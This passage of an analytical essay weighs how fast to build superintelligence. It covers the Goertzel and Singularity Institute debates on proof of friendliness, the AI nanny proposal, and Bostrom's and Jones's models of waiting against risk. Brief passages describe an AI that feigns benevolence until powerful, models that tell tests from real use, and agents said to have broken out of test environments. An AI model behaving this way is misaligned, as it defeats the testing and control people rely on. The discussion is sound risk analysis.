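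Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had taken a similar view of pace in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wanted the builders of a superintelligence to give it friendly goals, and he thought that developing it with great care, but as soon as possible, would minimise the overall risk because it could then help people survive nanotechnology and other dangers. This advice is hard to follow when care takes time, because it does not specify how much speed to give up for how much safety. For example, it does not settle whether a developer should finish next year or take ten years to build a much safer system.

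The Singularity Institute took much the same position in 2010. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) expected AI's benefits and competitive advantages to make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce, and they promoted research on friendly AI instead. This left no way to impose the demand for proof on people who rejected it, such as Goertzel.

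### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

The institute had helped to fund Goertzel's open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research there. By 2010 the institute's supporters were telling him on his blog that building AGI without a proof of friendliness was equivalent to killing everybody. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) named the belief behind these comments the Scary Idea and explained why he rejected it. The Scary Idea is that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

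He found no clear argument for it in print, so he assembled one from four premises he attributed to the institute and its followers.

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
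4. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if the premises are true. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He was much more doubtful about the other premises. Human values seemed robust to him, since they have changed over the centuries and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes after a takeoff, and expected experiments with early systems to reveal which features mattered.

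In a later exchange with the institute, he added that the odds of a random mind being dangerous are irrelevant, because nobody proposes to build one. He wanted to give an AI a friendly-looking set of goals, raise it with care and integrate it into society. This is a good reply to the argument as he had heard it. But modern developers do not fully choose their systems' goals, since training can reward an intended goal and an unintended one equally. The danger therefore depends on which goals training tends to produce, and in 2010 neither side had much evidence about that.

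His hope that intelligence brings kindness also met resistance. In the discussion of Goertzel's essay (2010) on LessWrong, a website where many of the institute's supporters wrote, one commenter argued that a very intelligent AI would cooperate with people because both could gain from trade indefinitely. The argument rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better than you at everything can gain by trading with you, because they cannot do everything at once. Nesov pointed out that this compares trading with people only to ignoring them. An AI might also have an option that human traders rarely have, which is to turn the people, or the matter they are made of, into something more productive. Trade would then no longer be its best option.

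Goertzel's argument that values are robust has a similar gap. Human values have changed among people who share nearly all of their psychology and who could resist changes they disliked. An AI with slightly mistaken values might face no such resistance. Yudkowsky and colleagues did not want to freeze values either, and remarked that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. But they worried that most random changes to values would be for the worse.

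Goertzel was more persuasive about takeoff. He was right that pointing out a frightening possibility doesn't show that it is probable, and nobody had shown that a sudden leap was likely. But he could not show that it was unlikely either. Someone who cannot tell whether a risk is 2% or 50% has a reason to learn more about it, and perhaps to be careful while learning.

### What a proof would have to cover

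Goertzel's deeper objection was that no one could meet the institute's condition. A mathematical proof applies to a mathematical object, and applying it to a real computer depends on our understanding of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. He also argued that no proof could rule out unforeseen events, such as an alien race waiting to eat us once we reach an IQ of 333.

He also doubted that anyone could state the goal precisely enough to prove something about it. People know what they value largely through habit, empathy and experience, and an AI would probably have to learn those values by living among them, with no guarantee of success. He thought that even with a precise goal, guaranteeing that an AI would keep to it might require an absurd amount of computing power. GOLEM, his own design for an AI that would keep to its goals, had this defect. He suspected that any highly intelligent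 system with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) added that a proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.

The institute was asking for less than some of this implies. When a commenter asked in 2008 whether anyone could ever be 100% certain of a design, Yudkowsky replied that he did not mean that. He wanted a precise definition of friendliness and a proof that the AI has this property when it starts, assuming the computer chips work correctly. In 2010 he and his colleagues wrote that strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do might be possible, although nobody can guarantee the outcome of its dealings with the world. They compared this to inspecting the program of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. An inspector could have seen that it searched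 for winning positions rather than losing ones, but could not have told that it would beat Garry Kasparov.

They wanted proof because of the number of changes involved. An AI that rewrites itself might make a million alterations to its code, one after another, and none of them may have catastrophic effects. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of getting through them all would be

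(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

For a 99% chance, the risk from each alteration would have to be about one in a hundred million. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, people would need roughly 300 million trials without a failure, which helps explain why the institute hoped for mathematical proof. But the calculation assumes that nobody notices a corrupted goal in time to repair it. If an AI improved slowly and people checked it at every stage, a much higher rate of error might be tolerable. Proof is therefore most needed in a hard takeoff, the premise Goertzel found least well supported.

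His remarks about physics and aliens do not count against this more modest demand, since the institute had already given up on guaranteeing outcomes. His doubts about stating the goal do, because friendliness, unlike winning at chess, is not easy to define. Deep Blue's programmers had also written the search that an inspector would look for, whereas nobody writes the goals of a modern neural network, and researchers still cannot reliably identify them by examining the network. The institute's more modest guarantee is therefore harder to achieve for such systems than it looked in 2010.

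Later researchers have tried to make proof less demanding. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposed using methods in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. This suits the problem, because people will have to check systems more capable than themselves. With enough questions, the chance that the verifier accepts a false mathematical statement can be made as small as one likes, for instance 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But the chance of catastrophe also depends on whether the statement captures what people mean by safety, which questioning the prover cannot establish.

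### From "no proof" to "go ahead"

Instead of proof, Goertzel proposed experiments. Researchers would build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. They would try to develop a solid theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superintelligence or pause because of the risks. He argued that people would make this choice with far better knowledge than they had in 2010.

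If safety cannot be proved, requiring proof before building AGI means never building it. Goertzel was therefore right that anyone who thinks permanent relinquishment would be worse than some small risk has to give up the demand for proof. But that does not justify proceeding on whatever evidence developers happen to have. Regulators make manufacturers test a new aircraft before it carries passengers, even though nobody can prove that it will never crash. A government could likewise require a developer to show that its systems behave well under pressure, or that people can reliably shut them down, without asking for certainty.

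Goertzel's plan depends on a demand of this kind. He allowed for a pause if the early systems looked dangerous, so he must have thought that some evidence could justify one. He and the institute differed mainly over when to ask for evidence. Yudkowsky wanted it before anyone built a general intelligence, while Goertzel wanted to build some modest ones first.

The later date has an advantage because people learn from working systems. It also carries risks that Goertzel passed over too quickly. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, knowing that people would destroy it if they saw what it was. In that case, researchers who studied early systems could become confident in a wrong theory. This is now a practical problem because models can often distinguish tests from real use.

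Goertzel also gave little reason to expect that people would be able to pause when the time came. In the same essay, he wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. Two years later, he and Pitt, a colleague at his company Novamente, argued that a ban would become hopeless after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces politicians and the public that human-level AI is close. AGI's value would then be too obvious, and some countries would keep developing it whatever the others agreed. Good experimental evidence about the ethics of AGI would presumably arrive around that moment or later, so on Goertzel's account people would learn whether they should pause at about the time they lost the ability to do so.

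That inconsistency does not make the plan wrong, but anyone who wants to build first and decide later should prepare the means of stopping in advance, for example by agreeing on what evidence would trigger a pause and who could order one. Developers have since built many early systems, mostly chatbots and software agents rather than butlers, and researchers have learned a lot from them. But mostly the companies, rather than humanity as a whole, have decided each time whether to continue.

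### The institute's unwritten argument

From January to May 2012, Goertzel debated these questions in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel complained that the institute's members kept making a strong claim and then retreating from it. He recalled that Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, told a Rutgers University class in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he challenged the argument about random minds, he said, she argued only that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had much the same conversation with at least five others from the institute, including Yudkowsky.

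He asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was common at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write one for whatever he believed after working through the reasoning.

This was a serious admission from an organisation devoted to rationality, and the retreat to "better safe than sorry" fails for the same reason as Leitl's rule in 2001. But a risk can be well above zero and still far below near-certain doom. Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would *most probably* be destructive. That threshold is much too high. If his project had a 30% chance of ending humanity, it would probably not be destructive, yet hardly anyone would want him to continue. A well-supported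 estimate far below "almost sure" would have justified caution without the Scary Idea, but the institute had not published one either.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) considers whether a highly intelligent AI might have a trivial goal. Goertzel's recurring example was an AI that rearranges every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser, following Bostrom, held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. Goertzel granted that this might be true in principle but doubted it would happen in practice. He thought an AI in contact with the world would drift away from such a stupid goal, and even from a more respectable one like calculating the digits of pi. A reader pointed out that some people happily devote their lives to pi. This weakens the claim that intelligence tends to lead minds away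 from narrow pursuits, though it does not show what a superintelligence would want.

Goertzel ended by admitting that both sides relied mostly on intuition. He could defend by argument only the claim that OpenCog might plausibly reach human-level intelligence and might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, though he believed a good deal more than that. He added that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but banning someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria.

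This is a fair description of politics, but it is a poor principle for AGI, because everyone would share the consequences of a failure. It better suits ventures whose failures fall mainly on the people who chose to join them. Goertzel and Muehlhauser had both conceded that their arguments were weaker than their convictions, and only Goertzel was trying to build AGI.

### Between proof and haste

Goertzel and Pitt thought there were options besides holding AGI back or plunging into the unknown. They accepted that nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI and looked for ways to make one "significantly more likely than not". Some of their nine suggestions concern upbringing. Developers would build an AI able to learn ethics by example and practice as well as by rule, and would teach it in stages, much as people teach children. Others concern structure, such as giving the AI stable goals and creating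 a community of AGIs that could correct a member that went wrong. They conceded that the community would offer no protection if one member went through a hard takeoff and left the others behind.

Two of the suggestions concern the pace of development. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go relatively slowly, with people closely involved. They also wanted developers to reach advanced AGI sooner rather than later, before the world had so much technical infrastructure that people with little interest in ethics could build AGI by brute force. Developers could do both by hurrying towards the first AGI and slowing down once they have it. But hurrying leaves less time to work out the ethical theory, which they also wanted to advance alongside the software. They said that nobody could estimate how much their measures would improve the odds. Without some estimate, a developer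 who adopts all nine cannot tell whether to go ahead or keep working.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed a much wider range of proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which first appeared as a technical report in 2013. Some were measures for society to take, such as regulating research, enhancing human abilities or giving up AGI altogether. Others would constrain an AI from outside, such as by confining it to an isolated computer. Still others would make the AI safe by design, perhaps by having it learn human values or by building an "oracle" that only answers questions. Very few of these proposals come with anything close to a proof of safety, so anyone who insists on certainty has to reject nearly all of them. The alternative is to compare risks, asking how much each proposal would help and how long it would take to develop.

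In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel himself took the strangest of the middle positions. He suggested building a mildly superhuman AI to hold back the arrival of anything smarter. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would rule out changing those goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. It would suppress technologies that threatened its mission, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and listen to thoughtful people who suspected it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

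Goertzel, a self-described rebel who hated bosses, disliked the idea but thought it might be necessary. He believed people could not stop technology, small groups would be able to do more and more damage with it, and human institutions were too slow to keep watch. He also thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably turned out well. A year after warning against halting AGI out of speculative fear, he was proposing that an AI enforce a delay of up to two centuries.

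Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that the nanny would be so much easier to build. They suggested that it would probably need goals that survive radical self-modification, which is the hard part of making a friendly AI. Goertzel replied that a nanny would not need to modify itself radically, and Muehlhauser answered that an advanced AI would want to, because it could then pursue its goals more effectively. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel Interviews Michael Anissimov*, another of Goertzel's debates with a member of the institute, agreed with Goertzel that a nanny would probably require less understanding than a fully friendly AI. But the commenter thought Anissimov was right to question Goertzel's certainty that he could design a working nanny.

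The nanny would have to be a good deal safer than the superintelligence it postponed. Let *n* be the chance that the nanny itself causes an existential catastrophe, *p* the risk from building superintelligence now, and *p′* the risk after the delay. Leaving other dangers aside, the nanny lowers the total risk if

1 − (1 − *n*)(1 − *p′*) < *p*.

For example, if 200 years of research would cut the risk from 30% to 5%, the nanny is worth building as long as its own risk is below about 26%. That condition may not be easy to meet. A machine that watches everyone and commands the world's robots could do lasting damage if its makers specified its goals badly, and its resistance to having them changed would make the mistake hard to fix. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect answer. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he replied that the AI did not need to be absolutely safe, only better than the alternatives.

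Goertzel also admitted that he had picked the figure of 200 years for convenience. An ordinary pause of that length would be very hard to defend, since billions of people would die of diseases that a more advanced AI might have cured. His AI nanny, however, would have instructions to help abolish disease and involuntary death during the pause.

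## What delay costs, and how long it is worth waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, delaying it by a year would allow tens of millions of preventable deaths. Calculations of existential risk leave these deaths out. Bostrom (2026) centers his analysis on them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asking how long it is worth waiting if only the interests of people already alive matter.

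### The surgery analogy

By 2025 Yudkowsky, who had once told people to hurry, was calling for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He and Nate Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replied that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because most people now alive would otherwise die within a few decades.

Critics of AI development have often compared it to Russian roulette, as Leitl did in 2001. Bostrom preferred to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient will probably survive any given day, but the risks add up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Waiting a while may be sensible if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

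He began with a simpler choice, between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, he assumed that people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. With it, he assumed that medicine could keep everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old is today. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the AI immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

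(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This startling figure depends on the end of ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

The calculation also gives the same result for some very different gambles. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that a 97% chance of killing everyone gives the same average life expectancy as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second deal, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the calculation is not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, and it ignores how the extra years are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different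 from allowing a technology to proceed. His reply seems fair, but it also means that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify building superintelligence.

### How long to wait

Developers are not limited to now or never. If safety improves with time, they can wait, and the question is when to stop waiting.

Let *P(t)* be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence after *t* years, and suppose that this chance falls at a constant rate *k*. Let *m* be the background hazard, which here is the yearly chance that a person dies of something else. The chance that someone now alive both lives to see the launch and survives it is

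e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P(t)*).

The best time to launch is when this is as large as possible. Waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer, which is worth *kP* per year. It also means that some people die first, and each of them loses a 1 − *P* chance of a good outcome, which costs *m*(1 − *P*) per year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as *kP* is greater than *m*(1 − *P*), and it stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

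*P* = *m* / (*k* + *m*).

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. An average of 40 years left corresponds to a background hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The threshold is then 0.025/(0.025 + 0.1), or 20%, and the risk takes about nine years to fall that far.

This simple version ignores the value of life before the launch. People who die in the fifth year of a delay have had years that a fatal launch today would have taken from them. Bostrom includes these years in his appendix, where the threshold is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*), with *m*₀ as the hazard before a successful launch and *m*₁ as the hazard after it. Because *m*₁ is only 1/1,400, the answer hardly changes, and he gets 9.4 years for the same example. Raising life expectancy after the launch from 1,400 years to a million would shorten the wait by about three months.

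His results for other cases, which assume the same life expectancies, include these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
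| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who recomputed the figures found the mistake, and Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If progress is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch at once unless the risk falls by more than about 2.3% a year. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon done and waiting longer adds almost nothing. The longest waits are justified at rates in between, but with a starting risk of 50% they never exceed ten years. Someone pessimistic about safety research could therefore favour launching immediately.

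The background hazard of 2.5% is too high for the near future. People have about 40 years left on average, but most are fairly young, so their deaths will not be spread evenly over that time. The 62 million deaths a year are only about 0.75% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. If the hazard stayed at 0.75%, the nine-year wait in the example would become about 20 years. The best answer is probably between nine and 20 years, because the death rate of people alive now will rise as they age. So even with the same values, Bostrom's simplification overstates the harm of delay.

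### Living people or humanity

Now suppose the goal is humanity's survival. Deaths from disease are still terrible, but humanity survives them because new people are born. The background hazard is then the yearly chance that something other than AI causes human extinction. If we assume that chance is 0.1%, the threshold falls from 20% to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. The risk takes about 39 years to fall from 50% to 1%.

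The two answers come from the same formula and the same forecast of safety progress. This is what each would mean for living people and for humanity:

| | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person now alive lives to see a safe superintelligence | 50% | 64% | 37% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 50% | 79% | 95% |

The extra 30 years greatly improve humanity's chances but are bad for the average person now alive, who will probably die before the launch. How long to wait therefore depends on how much the lives of people who do not exist yet matter. Philosophers call a view "person-affecting" if it counts only the interests of existing people, or of those who will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts the loss of everyone who could have lived if humanity had survived.

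The gap is wider when safety improves slowly. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately at 50% risk on the person-affecting view, but to wait about 170 years on the impersonal view. Constant progress over 170 years is not a realistic forecast, but the example shows that two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree completely about a pause.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had set out the impersonal view long before. He estimated that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, could support so many people that each second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. He still put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses only a minute fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that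 reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. On this view, the main reason to stop waiting is that something else might wipe humanity out first.

The same essay considered people who accept only person-affecting obligations. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe, and Bostrom thought they should therefore put more emphasis on speed. His 2026 paper dismayed many readers who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, but it mostly puts numbers on a position he had described 23 years earlier, when he chose to work out the other view in detail.

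### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then made the person-affecting model more realistic in several ways. People often care less about the distant future than about the next few years. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 years now, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, down from 35 times as much. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 44%. In the running example, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

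Superintelligence might also make life better. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as it is now, the wait would shrink from 11.3 years to 6.7. Even if the future were infinitely good, the wait would still be about three and a half years, because a better future gives people more reason to live long enough to reach it but also more reason not to ruin it by launching too soon. When the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch rather than a later one, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

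The last adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, which suggests that people value additional years less when they already expect many. Using a typical estimate from health economics of how quickly that value declines, Bostrom found that the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, at which point a launch would still carry a risk of about 21%. The estimate comes from research on lives of ordinary length, so it may be a poor guide to how people feel about living for centuries, and an even poorer one to how they feel about risking everyone else's life along with their own.

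### A short pause just before deployment

Bostrom thinks it is unrealistic to treat a year of delay as equally useful whenever it comes, as these calculations do. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems that may differ from it in important ways. Once it exists, they can study it directly under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects a burst of progress at that stage, then a slowdown as they run out of easier problems.

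In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5% a year. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then by 25% over the following year, then by 5% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. If the risk is 50% today, it will be about 39% when AGI arrives. The best policy is then to hold the system back for 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk, to 20%. If the risk had kept falling by 5% a year, the same pause would have cut it only to about 36%.

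If developers could also choose how soon to reach AGI, the best policy in this scenario would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years earlier, but at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%.

This is the most practical part of his analysis, and also the part that depends most on assumptions. He chose the 70% and 25% to illustrate the burst he expects, and we need evidence to tell whether safety research speeds up like this. The advice also assumes that developers can keep an AGI under control while they study it. The agents at OpenAI that broke out of their test environments in 2026 did so before any release, so some of the danger may come during the months when he wants people to work most carefully. If so, hurrying towards AGI would bring forward part of the risk as well as the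 opportunity to reduce it.

Bostrom also considered developers who do not know how dangerous their system is but can test it. They start with no idea whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails such a test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. Bostrom warns that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. It would also help less with systems that can tell tests from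 real use.

Bostrom does not claim that these models justify any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause imposed too early might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. He is relatively favorable to a leading developer using some of its lead to work on safety, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

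### Objections to counting only living people

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, said in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper horrified him. He cares about future generations, and the model gives that concern no weight. He also doubts that it describes what people now alive want. If you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question crazy. He was particularly alarmed that an immediate launch is sometimes the best choice in the calculations even at a risk of 95%. In the basic model, however, that happens only if waiting would never make AI safer. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be more than 15 years.

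Readers made similar objections in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Many also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people's concern for their children favours waiting but concern for their ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue was a different matter, and said it belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had put off and might never write.

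Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, thought the approach made no sense as a basis for public decisions. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view on its own, but that it may deserve some weight alongside others. He also thought that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves. But the model assumes that people don't mind if humanity ends, which goes much further than caring less about future people.

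Habryka is right on this point, and it matters a great deal. Another reader repeated Bostrom's basic calculation for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months and could expect about 1,120 more years of life. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and could still expect about 1,008. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. In every case in Bostrom's basic table where the best choice had been to launch immediately, it became a delay of at least four years. The argument for launching soon is therefore fragile, because even a modest concern for the future lengthens the wait considerably.

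The impersonal view also has difficulties. One defender of the paper objected that if every possible future person counts equally, the billions now alive count for almost nothing, and a tiny improvement in humanity's prospects could justify almost any sacrifice of them. He cited a survey in which people asked directly did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. The survey is some evidence against the strongest impersonal views, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to extinction. Most people seem to hold a view between the two views, and for them the best wait in the running example would probably be between 9 and 39 years.

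Häggström also objected that the paper does not address consent. He accepts that requiring everybody on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy supports his point, because surgeons normally need the patient's permission, and an operation that goes wrong does not kill everyone else in the hospital. Bostrom partly answered this when Kulveit complained that the patient had no say. He said that working out the consequences of an operation can help the patient decide, and that the same can be done for AI, whoever makes the decision. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who has the right to act on it, and at present a few companies are making that choice.

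Someone who is dying might reply that nobody asked for their consent to a delay either. Some readers held that slower medical progress only denies such people a benefit, just as a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not killed the patients. Others replied that a government that forcibly stops the work is more like someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint. The difference between harming people and failing to save them probably does justify some extra caution about launching, since a failed launch would kill people who would otherwise have lived. But the deaths during a delay still matter, and anyone who proposes a pause of several decades should count them among its main drawbacks.

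### Life extension without superintelligence

Delay would do much less harm if people could live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees, and gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive would live to benefit from it. About as many people would die during that wait as would die during a delay of less than ten years today.

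He also modelled a steeper fall in death rates, in which they drop to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. That is still fairly short, partly because most of the safety gains in his scenario come early and partly because he discounts the future by 3% a year.

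One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a life-extending breakthrough is without superintelligence. He models safety progress in eight scenarios, but his main results assume that no such breakthrough will come in the next few decades. Other readers mentioned cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die during a delay might later be revived.

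Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a decent chance that cryonic preservation already works, but almost nobody signs up for it. More people would accept treatments against ageing, but research on them has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he sees as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. He offered no probabilities, which leaves a gap in his argument. The years he expects people to lose by waiting depend on how much medicine will achieve without superintelligence. But his critics gave no estimate either, and it would be rash to plan a long delay around a cure for ageing that nobody has found.

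It is also uncertain who would get the extra years. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. This argument assumes the treatments would reach them. If the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400 and no one else lived longer, average life expectancy would hardly change, and everyone else would have shared the risk with almost no benefit.

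### Growth and extinction in Jones's model

Besides longer life, many people hope that advanced AI will make them much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how great a risk of extinction that would justify. He imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. Society has to decide how many years to use it. Both figures are illustrative, and he chose the first to be generous to AI, since American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

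He valued the danger by what Americans are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of death. This implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth using. But as people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the 1% risk cancels the AI's 10% gain, and they should stop using it.

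How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra wealth loses value faster, as many economists assume (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having run a 4% risk of extinction. Well-being has an upper limit in that case, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a much larger risk.

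The answers are just as sensitive to the size of the danger. Under either assumption about wealth, a yearly risk of 2% is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the beginning, and people should not use the AI at all.

Jones found one important exception. People may reasonably accept a much larger risk of extinction if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because they are then risking life to gain life, and it no longer matters that extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. This agrees with Bostrom, whose high thresholds come mostly from assuming 1,400 years of life. Together, their results suggest that prosperity alone is a weak reason to accept a large existential risk, and that the argument for haste depends on whether superintelligence would greatly lengthen people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the best wait in the running example would rise from 9.4 years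 to nearly 20 under Bostrom's formula.

In Jones's simple model, the yearly danger never falls, so it cannot show how long to wait for safer AI. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* to let a society pause while safety improves. Houlden's results, corrected in August 2025 for a coding error, show that a temporary pause is best under some of the assumptions he tested.

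## How much safety extra time can buy

Bostrom's waiting times depend on how quickly the risk from AI falls during a delay. He had to assume this rate because nobody has measured it. Time alone doesn't make AI safer, so the value of a delay depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

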